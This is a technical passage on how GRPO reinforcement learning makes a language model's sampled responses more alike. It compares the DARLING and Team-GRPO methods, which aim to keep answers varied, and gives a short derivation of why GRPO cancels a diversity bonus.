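Reinforcement learning can also make the responses in a group more alike. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, but its average number of distinct answers on a test of variety fell from 5.28 to 2.08. With their own method, DARLING, which multiplies each response's reward by the share of the group that differs from it in meaning, the win rate was 55.2% and the average number of distinct answers was 5.49. The gain can't be attributed to rewarding variety alone,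 because DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Gao and colleagues show that GRPO undermines such a bonus by making responses compete. With two responses of quality $q_1$ and $q_2$, a distance $d$ between them and a bonus of weight $\lambda$, the first response's advantage before any division is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 - q_2)(1 + \lambda d)$$

If both responses are equally good, this is zero whether they are different answers or copies of the same answer. Larger groups reduce the problem but don't remove it.

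Team-GRPO, an alternative to GRPO, credits each response with what it adds to the whole group's reward. Two good but different answers can then both receive credit, so the policy can learn to keep both instead of favouring one because of a meaningless gap in their scores. In tests with Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended prompts, GRPO's answers grew increasingly alike in every run, while Team-GRPO kept its answers varied and made them more useful as a set, including when a separate AI judge scored them.
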